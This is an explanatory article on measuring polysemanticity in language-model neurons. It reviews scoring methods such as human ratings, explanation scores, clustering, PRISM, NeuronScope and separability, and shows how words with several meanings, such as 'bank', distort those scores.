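# Measuring polysemanticity in language-model neurons, and how shared word forms distort the measure

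## What a polysemantic neuron is, and why a shared word complicates the count

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single units in a neural network to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how these networks work internally, hope to explain a model by explaining its parts, and the smallest convenient part is the neuron. A neuron is easy to describe if it fires for one recognisable thing, but hard to describe if it fires for several unrelated things. The number of neurons of each kind has largely determined which methods the field uses. Counting them requires a rule for deciding whether a neuron responds to one thing or two, and words with more than one meaning make that rule hard to apply.

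### Tokens, layers and neurons

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. The cuts depend on spelling, spacing and capital letters, so " bank" and " Bank" are two different tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied models in which "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. Meaning does not affect the cuts, so the model receives the same token for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river.

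GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through 12 layers, each of which adds to it. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) part, which works on each position separately. Each MLP part contains 3,072 neurons, so the model has 36,864 MLP neurons in total.

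A neuron consists of two lists of 768 numbers that training has set, plus one constant. The input weights, u, determine what the neuron responds to. The neuron multiplies them with the current residual stream x (after a rescaling step), adds up the products, adds the constant b and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ:

a = σ(u·x + b)

In GPT-2, the curve leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to about zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Each neuron has one activation at each token position, so a sentence of 20 tokens yields 737,280 activations. A neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

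As Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. Only the activation varies from token to token. A neuron that fires equally strongly on two unrelated inputs therefore makes the same direct contribution both times, and later parts of the model need other information to distinguish the two inputs.

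### One feature or several

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for a property that most people would recognise, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and did not commit to any, but they wrote with one in mind, in which a feature is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to.

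Some neurons are clearly polysemantic. In image models, some fire on pictures of dice and on pages of poetry, and nobody has proposed a concept that covers both. In a small language model of the Pythia family, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other word sequences with nothing evident in common.

A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons also responds to three kinds of object, but one word, cutlery, describes them all. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this distinction to Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2016 described "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of feature. The paper reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated. In practice the line can be hard to draw. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that fire on the names of athletes in particular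 sports and found good candidates. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most turned out to fire on anything to do with the sport, including athletes' names. Those are facets of one subject. But the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada, and it is a matter of judgement whether Canadian place names and hockey players are facets of one thing.

Some definitions of polysemanticity don't require the features to be unrelated. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active for more than one concept. The paper lists the top 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons for each class of text in a dataset and compares the lists. For the positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the lists overlapped by more than 60 percent. This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity under the stricter definition,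 because both classes consist of writing about films, and a neuron that responds to such writing would appear on both lists.

"Unrelated" also depends on who is judging. A neuron that tracked entropy would fire on text about a gas heating up and on text about two gases mixing, and a reader unfamiliar with entropy would call it polysemantic. Showing that a neuron is monosemantic is even harder. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond only to French text, but they stressed that this would be difficult to prove because it would require ruling out every rare feature the neuron might also respond to.

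### The case of "bank"

Now take a neuron that fires on "bank" in "the bank raised its interest rate" and again in "they moored the boat at the bank". The two meanings are about as far apart as dice and poetry. Yet the neuron has responded to something that both sentences contain, namely the word. Whether it has one feature or two depends on whether features are words or meanings, and the choice does not always push the count in the same direction:

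| What the neuron fires on | Count if features are words | Count if features are meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" as lender, "bank" as riverside | 1 | 2 |
| "bank" as lender only, "lender", "creditor" | 3 | 1 |
| "dice", "poetry" | 2 | 2 |

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that the usual measures count meanings without checking for shared words. These measures then treat a neuron that is active for both the lender and riverside senses of "bank" as a mixture of two unrelated concepts, when it may only be detecting the word. They call this a lexical confound, referred to here as a word-form confound. It can affect many common words, since more than 80 percent of frequent English words have more than one sense, according to a figure they take from psycholinguistics.

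We can expect such neurons because part of their input depends only on the token. At the position of " bank", the residual stream starts from the token's vector e, which is the same in both sentences. Attention and earlier layers then add a contribution c from the context, which differs. Ignoring the rescaling, the neuron's sum is u·e + u·c + b. If the shared term u·e is large, the neuron fires whatever the context. GPT-2 also reads from left to right. In "they walked to the bank and deposited a cheque", nothing before " bank" shows which kind of bank it is, so at that position the model has little information beyond the word itself.

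Ait Hou and Hwa accept that a neuron of this kind is probably useful for representing the word before the model has settled its meaning. They argue only that it should not count as evidence that the model has compressed two concepts into one neuron. This narrow claim seems right. A neuron for the word "bank" and another for financial contexts could together pick out the financial sense without either representing two unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call this arrangement composition. In their example, separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" jointly specify a living female soccer player.

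"Polysemous" is the term for words with several senses, while neurons are called "polysemantic". Linguists usually reserve "polysemy" for related senses, such as the bank as a firm and the bank as its building. They call "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside homonyms, which get separate dictionary entries. Ait Hou and Hwa still use "polysemous" for "bank". The distinction matters for the count because a neuron that fires for the firm and the building is closer to the cutlery neuron than to the one for dice and poetry.

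### Superposition

The compression Ait Hou and Hwa refer to is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons. They suggested that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in activation space. With 3,072 neurons, at most 3,072 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears faintly active.

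*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why sharing can be worthwhile despite the errors it causes. Suppose a network has a single number in which to store two features, each present independently in a fraction p of inputs. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. The positive part of the number is then read as the first feature and the negative part as the second. This is exact unless both features are present, in which case they cancel to zero and both are missed. That happens in a fraction p² of inputs, so sharing produces an average of 2p² errors per input. Storing only one feature and ignoring the other produces an average of p. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors whenever p is below one half, and far fewer when the features are rare. At p = 0.01, the averages are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without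 it. This result depends on the cut at zero, because a linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues saw networks learn such solutions on their own when they trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored extra ones in overlapping directions when they were rarely active. The researchers were cautious about how much of this applies to real models.

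If superposition occurs among a layer's neurons, some of them must be polysemantic, because a layer that responds to far more features than it has neurons must have neurons that respond, on average, to more than one. The converse does not follow, though many papers treat each polysemantic neuron as a sign of superposition.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A rotation is the simplest example of neurons responding to several features without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, one each, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation restores the original. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, not by what individual neurons respond to. The directions must overlap, and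 a single procedure must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

Training may discourage rotated features in an MLP layer, because the curve σ acts on each neuron separately and features that line up with the neurons' axes are easier to handle cleanly. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis. However, this effect may be weak when features seldom occur together, and some computations call for mixing anyway. For example, a network can compute xy as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Neurons that help with this respond to both x and y, even though the layer has enough neurons to represent the two quantities separately.

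Some features may also not be single directions. Superposition, as defined above, assumes that each feature has one direction and that its strength is the distance along it. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that trained language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. A neuron involved in such a representation could look mixed when someone tests it against a list of simple concepts.

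A more extreme possibility is a code with no features. Ten neurons that are either on or off can give each of 1,024 items its own pattern, and each neuron is then on for 512 items that need not have anything in common. Theorists use such codes to prove what networks can represent. Ordinary training probably does not produce them in pure form, but a network that had memorised many arbitrary facts might use something similar.

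Finally, polysemantic neurons can arise by accident. Lecomte et al. showed this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using toy networks with at least as many neurons as features. The weights start out random, so some neurons happen to be the best match for two unrelated features. Training strengthens these initial matches, and a penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise in the neurons, pushes each feature onto a single neuron. With n features and m neurons, two given features share their best match with probability 1/m, so the roughly n²/2 pairs produce about n²/(2m) collisions. In half of these, the features pull the neuron in opposite directions, so the output can still tell them apart and both stay. This predicts n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, and experiments with 256 features agreed. For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256, and about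 four in a network of 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature. The toy inputs never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did no harm. The effect would probably be smaller if features often occurred together.

Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured how much each of these causes contributes in trained networks. The word-form confound adds to that uncertainty because it affects how many neurons count as polysemantic and need explaining.

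### What depends on the count

Interpreting a model neuron by neuron works poorly if most neurons respond to unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this polysemanticity as the first of three observations that led researchers away from neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, and they study these directions instead of the neurons.

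The substitution takes computing time and makes the results less certain, because the SAE only approximates the model. It is worthwhile if neurons are too hard to interpret, but in 2026 several groups argued that they are not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most neurons have one main function. Polysemanticity scores, whether from human ratings or automatic methods, are part of the evidence in this dispute. A score that counts every neuron for the word "bank" as a mixture of finance and rivers makes neurons look less interpretable than they are and overstates the case for replacing them.

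## How to score a neuron: ratings, explanations, clusters and labelled concepts

A neuron for the word "bank" looks like a mixture of two unrelated concepts on some scores, but is among the easiest neurons in the model to explain on others. Researchers have built these scores from four kinds of evidence: people's judgements of the texts that activate a neuron, the accuracy of a written description of the neuron, how the activating texts cluster, and the neuron's activations on labelled texts. A high value suggests one concept on most scores, but several on cluster counts and the Polysemanticity Index.

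### Ratings by people

The simplest method is to show people the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask what the texts have in common. "Softmax Linear Units" (2022) used this method to test an activation function meant to make neurons respond to fewer things. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each, with the firings highlighted. They did not know which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons passed with the standard activation function and about 60 percent with the new one. In a model with 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 percent.

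The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of acceptable categories. Because a word form counts as a category, a shared word is enough to make a neuron look monosemantic. An evaluator who saw 20 snippets with "bank" highlighted would pass the neuron even if some were about lenders and others about riversides. The 80 percent threshold also makes neurons look monosemantic, since a neuron can pass when an unrelated second concept accounts for a fifth of its strongest activations. Pass rates also varied by evaluator. One of the three passed only about 20 percent of the standard neurons, while the other two passed about 40 percent, apparently because that evaluator was less willing to ignore weak activations.

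Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, replaced the pass mark with a scale from 0 to 14. Their annotator first wrote down an interpretation of the neuron and then scored it on five items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens with high activations | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the next tokens that the neuron makes more likely | 0–3 |
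| If some of those next tokens do not fit, whether their effects are clearly weaker | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum is 14, because a perfect mark on the third item leaves nothing to judge on the fourth. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, did not know whether they were scoring a neuron or an SAE feature. The team divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from each, to avoid looking only at the strongest activations. The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and SAE features. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis, and 12 for SAE features. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

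These results come from one annotator and a one-layer model with 512 neurons, so they may not carry over to larger models. They also don't show how many concepts a neuron has. A neuron with five unrelated concepts would score low, and so would a neuron with one concept that the annotator failed to recognise. A neuron that fires on every " bank", whatever the word means, would get full marks for confidence, fit and specificity, a total of 11 points without considering the next tokens.

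### Explanations that predict activations

Human ratings are too slow for a whole model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work in three steps. An explainer model, GPT-4, reads excerpts with the neuron's activation marked at each token and writes a short description. A simulator model then reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some text, without seeing the true values. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations â and the true ones a:

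score = corr(â, a)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it. The team produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

The choice of test texts affects the score. Bills and colleagues mixed top-activating texts with random ones. For a unit that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out. Bricken and colleagues instead drew half of their test examples from across the activation range and used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the activations. They also had a model predict, from the description alone, which next tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for SAE features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent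 by chance.

It is tempting to read a low score as a sign of several concepts. A simple calculation suggests that this is usually wrong. Suppose that a neuron is either on or off, that it is on at a fraction p of tokens, and that the simulator follows the description perfectly. If the description covers a fraction q of the firings and adds no false ones, the correlation is

√q × √((1 − p)/(1 − qp))

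which is close to √q when firings are rare. A neuron that fires equally often for two unrelated things would still score about 0.71 with a description of only one of them. It would need at least five equally common concepts to fall below 0.5. A description that joined both concepts with "or" would score 1.

Low scores therefore tend to involve some other failure as well. The explainer may have missed the pattern. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. The neurons had not changed, so the explainer must have caused part of the original shortfall. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people. The simulator may also fail, since nobody has established how well one language model can predict another's activations. And some neurons may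 respond to a single property that is hard to put into words.

A description of a neuron can score highly and still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The first checked whether a neuron fires on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others, and the second checked whether the neuron causally affects how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

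A neuron that detects a word should get a higher explanation score than one that detects a single sense of that word, even when both have a simple description. "The word 'bank'" is a short description, and a simulator can apply it by matching tokens. A neuron that fires on "bank" only in its lending sense needs a longer description, and the simulator has to work out the word's sense in every sentence.

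### Clusters of activating texts

Ratings and explanation scores can show that one description fails, but not how many descriptions a neuron needs. Cluster scores address this by converting each activating text into a vector and using an algorithm to group vectors that lie close together. The distance between two vectors is usually 1 minus their cosine similarity, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

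Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, takes the vector from the neuron's own input. Instead of adding up the entry-by-entry products of the residual stream x and the input weights u, Foote keeps them as a list:

v = u ⊙ x

The entries of the vector v record how much each part of the input contributed to the neuron's activation. Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 small and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 texts that produced at least 75 percent of the neuron's maximum activation. The clustering starts with each text in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are within an average distance of 0.5. The number of clusters remaining is a measure of polysemanticity, as is the mean or maximum distance between texts.

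This method split a neuron in layer 7 into six clusters. Two of them concerned numbers of events, and Foote found such related clusters to be common in GPT-2 small, so the number of clusters does not show how many *unrelated* concepts a neuron has. Another neuron had one main behaviour and a second that was almost 50 times rarer. In the calculation above, a description of the main behaviour alone would give that neuron an explanation score of 0.99. Clustering can reveal the rare behaviour because it does not average the two together.

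At " bank", x is e + c, the token's vector plus the context's contribution, so v = u⊙e + u⊙c. Both senses of the word share the term u⊙e. If it is large, their vectors are nearly parallel and fall into one cluster. Foote observed that very similar examples with the same activating token merged first. A word detector therefore tends to look monosemantic under this method.

Foote also clustered the vectors x without multiplying them by the weights. The typical distance within a cluster rose from 0.21 to 0.31, and the distance between clusters fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The choice of vector therefore changes the clusters. These distances are weaker evidence that the tighter clusters are the right ones, and Foote offers only anecdotal support for that claim.

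#### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), cluster the texts by what they are about. For each neuron they collect 1,000 excerpts of 512 tokens from the top 1 percent by average activation. A separate embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into k clusters, with k fixed at 5. A language model then labels each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. Finally, the embedding model turns the five labels into vectors d₁ to d₅, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

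score = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), summed over i < j

A high value means the labels are similar, which suggests one concept. The researchers set the number of clusters in advance, so that number carries no information.

A shared word is likely to make a neuron look more polysemantic here. The vector for a 512-token excerpt mostly reflects the passage's subject, so passages about rivers and passages about loans will tend to land in different clusters even if the neuron fired on "bank" in all of them. The labelling step then hides the shared word, because its prompt calls for overarching concepts and forbids listing the highlighted words or quoting words from the texts, which rules out the label "the word 'bank'".

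An example in the appendix of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* may show this at the level of letters. The labels for one SAE feature in GPT-2 small include "A person's name containing 'ib'", one about International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis, and one about financial institutions, names and medical scans. The first two make sense together if the feature detects the letters "ib", which occur in "IBM" and "fibrosis". Their meanings are unrelated, so comparing the labels makes the feature look highly polysemantic.

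The score also depends on the labels being accurate. Kopf and colleagues tested this by having a language model write ten texts for each label and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They measured the probability that a text written for the label activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85 and all five together averaged 0.65. Picking the best of several labels inflates the result, so the 0.85 should be compared with the 0.65 that the best of five reached when the team gave neurons the labels of other neurons.

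For Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model, the average over all labels was only 0.52, and the labels were about as dissimilar as labels drawn at random. The team suggests that Llama's neurons respond to more diverse things, but inaccurate labels would produce the same result. Seven people rated eight examples, and their ratings agreed well with the score. But they worked from clusters that the method had already made, so their agreement supports the comparison of labels, not the clustering.

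#### NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about the neuron instead of texts. GPT-4o drafts several explanations and splits them into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into groups. The number of groups, which the algorithm determines, is the measure of polysemanticity. GPT-4o then rewrites one condition per group, up to five times, to improve its explanation score. This rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 but did not change the number of groups, because it happens after the clustering.

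The team studied the 200 neurons that fired most often in each of four layers per model. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B, but between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The models could really differ, or GPT-4o could have written longer or more varied explanations for Llama's neurons. Such explanations can produce more groups because they contain more conditions.

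A single token can add to the count, as it did for one Llama neuron. An earlier method had described the neuron as firing on the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope's output has three entries: the token "Rolla", names of towns linked to notable institutions, and names of any populated place. The first entry is a special case of the second, and the second is a special case of the third. NeuronScope counts three concepts, though a reader would probably see one, with "Rolla" as a prominent example.

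#### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, developed a score for image models that compares each of its parts with chance. For each neuron (strictly, each channel of a convolutional network), they take the 50 image patches with the highest activations, turn them into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and try between two and five clusters. They then compute three numbers:

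- S measures how separate the clusters are. If a is a patch's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). S is the average silhouette for the best number of clusters.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the dataset's own image classes. It is the mutual information between clusters and classes, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
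- D measures how clearly each cluster matches a name. It is the average gap in similarity between the best and the second-best of 1,602 text prompts.

For each number, they generate 20 values under a chance baseline, subtract the baseline mean, divide by the baseline standard deviation, and pass the result through a curve that maps 0 to 0.5 and large values to nearly 1. The index is the product of the three results:

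PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

If all three are at chance level, the neuron's score is 0.5³ = 0.125. A high score means that the patches form several distinct groups that are easy to name. Neurons in the last stage of the ResNet-50 image model scored higher than those in the previous stage.

The other cluster scores would also benefit from a comparison with chance, but the baseline for S looks wrong. Gupta and Kumar produce it by rotating all the vectors together. This preserves every distance between the vectors, so S should change only through randomness in the clustering. Yet they report that Ŝ alone perfectly separates real neurons from the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. The index is also unstable. Rankings from 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with rankings from 50, and values of D from two different text encoders correlated at 0.21.

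Gupta and Kumar expect the index to extend to language models. For the "bank" neuron, texts about rivers and texts about loans would probably form separate clusters, match different topic classes and have clear names. All three parts of the index would then be high, and none would account for the same word appearing in both clusters.

### Labelled concepts

The scores so far are based on concepts found in whatever activates the neuron. The alternative is to choose the concepts first, collect texts labelled with them, and see how the neuron's activations relate to the labels.

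A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts a label from the activations of at most k neurons. It computes a weighted sum of those activations,

β₀ + β₁a₁ + ... + βₖaₖ

and predicts that the feature is present if the sum is above zero. Gurnee and colleagues varied k to study how widely a model spreads a feature over its neurons. If one neuron predicts the label almost as well as many do, that neuron carries most of the information about it. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread out. A probe shows which neurons carry a given feature, and not how many features a given neuron has. Measuring polysemanticity this way takes probes for many features and a check on whether the same neuron does well for several unrelated ones.

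Shared words can mislead a probe in either direction. If "bank" is common in the finance texts and absent from the others, a neuron that detects the word will look like a finance neuron. If the other texts use "bank" often enough to mean a riverbank, the same neuron will no longer look like a finance neuron.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared two scores that use labels. Their "neurons" are entries of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons, but the formulas apply to both. The first score measures overlap between classes, as in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Each class gets a list of the 80 neurons with the highest average activation, and the score is the number of neurons on every list divided by the number on at least one. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was about 38 percent for four parts of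 speech and about 9 percent for the 14 classes of an encyclopedia dataset. Part of that difference may arise because a neuron has to appear on 14 lists instead of four to count as shared.

An overlap ignores how strongly a neuron fires for each class. The team's second measure, the concept separability score, compares the whole distributions. Let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of a neuron's activations in k classes, and let M be their average. H stands for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

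JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

The score for one neuron is √(JSD/log₂ k), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the neuron's activation distributions in the k classes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The team averages the score over a layer and interprets a high value as monosemanticity. On five datasets, Gemma's hidden state scored between 0.31 and 0.41, and the best of the SAEs in the main comparison scored between 0.45 and 0.71.

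The score has some practical value. When Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from the models while keeping the others, partially suppressing activations worked more selectively where separability was higher, with a correlation of 0.77 across settings. But separability is not quite the same as monosemanticity. A neuron that always outputs 4 for one concept and 8 for another scores 1, although it responds to both. The team accepts this and argues that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic because the concept can be identified from its activation. A neuron that responds to something unrelated to the labels scores 0, regardless of how many concepts it has.

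Two details of the calculation may favour SAE features over neurons. The team gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one class, which can happen by chance if the unit rarely fires. They also estimate the distributions from histograms, which can make two samples from the same distribution look different when there are few activations and the bins are narrow.

A neuron that detects a single word looks polysemantic if the word occurs in both classes, because the distributions are then closer together and the score is lower. If the word occurs in only one class, the distributions are further apart and the neuron looks as if it detects that class.

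### One neuron, many answers

A hypothetical neuron shows how much these choices matter. It fires at 8 on "bank" in both "river bank" and "bank loan", and at 4 on "lender".

For a cluster count, each text needs a vector. Let the four entries stand for the word "bank", the word "lender", the subject of lending and the subject of rivers, and suppose that the embedding gives subjects twice the weight of words. "River bank" is then (1, 0, 0, 2), "bank loan" is (1, 0, 2, 0) and "lender" is (0, 1, 2, 0). Each vector has length √5. The product of the last two is 4, so their similarity is 4/5 and their distance is 0.2. A second embedding gives words twice the weight of subjects. A third is like the first but adds an entry of 3 to every vector, because text embeddings often have a large part in common. With Foote's merging rule and cut-off of 0.5, the results are:

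| Embedding | "River bank" to "bank loan" | "Bank loan" to "lender" | "River bank" to "lender" | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects weigh more | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2 (lending, rivers) |
| Words weigh more | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2 ("bank", "lender") |
| Subjects weigh more, large common part | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 1 |

The first two embeddings give the same number of clusters but different interpretations of the neuron: under the first, it responds to both lending and rivers, while under the second, it detects two words. The number of clusters also depends on the cut-off. With the first embedding, a cut-off of 0.1 gives three clusters and a cut-off of 0.95 gives one.

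Fixing the number of clusters, as PRISM does, makes the score depend on the number chosen. If each label's vector is the average of the text vectors in its cluster, the first embedding with two clusters gives a similarity of 0.11 between the labels. With three clusters, the pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.33. The neuron looks more monosemantic with three clusters because a coherent group has been split into two similar ones. In their tests, Kopf and colleagues found that more clusters improved the best label for a neuron but made the average label worse.

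The separability score depends on the classes instead. Suppose that the rivers class contains only "river bank" and that the lending class is half "bank loan" and half "lender". All activations in the first class are 8, so its entropy is 0. The second class is split evenly between 8 and 4, so its entropy is 1 bit. The average distribution is three quarters 8 and one quarter 4, with an entropy of 0.81. The divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, and the score is √0.31 = 0.56. Other ways of drawing the classes give other results for the same activations:

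| Classes | Separability |
|---|---|
| "River bank" against "bank loan" | 0 |
| Rivers against lending | 0.56 |
| "River bank" against "bank loan" against "lender" | 0.76 |
| The word "bank" against the word "lender" | 1 |

If the histogram's bins are so wide that 4 and 8 fall into the same one, all four scores drop to 0.

The neuron responds similarly to both senses of "bank" and less to "lender", and each of these results correctly reflects part of that behaviour. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the embedding, the number of clusters or the cut-off, the classes and the bins used to compute it. It also helps to know which words the activating texts share, but none of these methods routinely outputs them.

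### What each score needs and misses

| Score | What it needs | What a high value suggests | How a detector for "bank" tends to look | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent rule | Top-activating texts and a few minutes of a person's time | One concept | Monosemantic | Second concepts behind less than a fifth of the firings |
| 0–14 rubric (Bricken and colleagues) | Texts from the whole activation range, next-token effects, a careful annotator | A clear and specific rule | Monosemantic | The number of concepts |
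| Explanation score (Bills and colleagues) | An explainer model, a simulator model and test texts | An accurate description | Monosemantic | Whether the neuron, the explainer or the simulator caused a low score |
| Neuron embeddings (Foote) | The neuron's weights and inputs, a cut-off | Several concepts, if the measure is the number of clusters | Monosemantic | Whether the clusters are unrelated |
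| PRISM (Kopf and colleagues) | A text embedding, a labelling model, a fixed number of clusters | One concept | Polysemantic | Shared words, and the number of concepts |
| NeuronScope (Liu and colleagues) | Written explanations and a text embedding | Several concepts | Either, depending on how the explainer words its conditions | Conditions that are special cases of others |
| Polysemanticity Index (Gupta and Kumar) | Classes, CLIP and chance baselines | Several concepts that are easy to name | Polysemantic, in a version for text | Concepts that activate the neuron only moderately |
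| Sparse probe (Gurnee and colleagues) | Labelled texts | A neuron that carries the feature | A finance neuron, if only the finance texts contain the word | Any concept without a label |
| Concept separability (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Labelled texts with enough activations in each class | Different activations for different classes | Polysemantic if both classes contain the word, monosemantic if one does | Whether the neuron is silent for any class |

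## Finding the neurons that detect tokens

How much shared words distort a polysemanticity score depends on how many neurons respond to single words, and researchers can look for such neurons directly. The simplest kind is a token detector, which fires almost every time a particular token, or one of a few variants of it, appears and almost never otherwise. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) sets out a strict test for token detectors and applies it to OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

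### The 95 percent rule

OPT suits such a test because its activation function, ReLU, turns every negative sum into exactly zero. A neuron is therefore either on or off at each token position, and nobody has to decide how strong a firing must be to count. Voita and colleagues ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, forum posts and program code through the models. They then applied three steps to the neurons in the lower half of each network:

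1. Count how many different tokens it takes to account for at least 95 percent of the neuron's firings. Keep the neuron if the answer is between one and five.
2. Among the tokens that trigger the neuron, keep those on which it fires at least 95 percent of the time.
3. Add up the firings on the tokens kept in step 2. The neuron is a token detector if they make up at least 95 percent of all its firings.

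They left out the marker that opens each text, because it causes most of the firings of many neurons.

Suppose a neuron fires 620 times on " bank", 340 times on " banks" and 40 times on other tokens. Two tokens account for 96 percent of its 1,000 firings, so the neuron passes step 1. Step 2 also uses how often each token occurs. If the texts contain " bank" 640 times and " banks" 350 times, the neuron fires on 97 percent of the occurrences of each, so both tokens stay. They still account for 96 percent of the firings, so the neuron is a token detector.

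Now suppose that the texts contain " banks" 567 times and that the neuron still fires on only 340 of them. That is 60 percent, so " banks" no longer counts. " bank" accounts for 62 percent of the firings. Even if the neuron fired reliably on every token other than these two, the total would only be 66 percent, so the neuron fails the test. Something other than the token, presumably the context, determines whether it fires on " banks".

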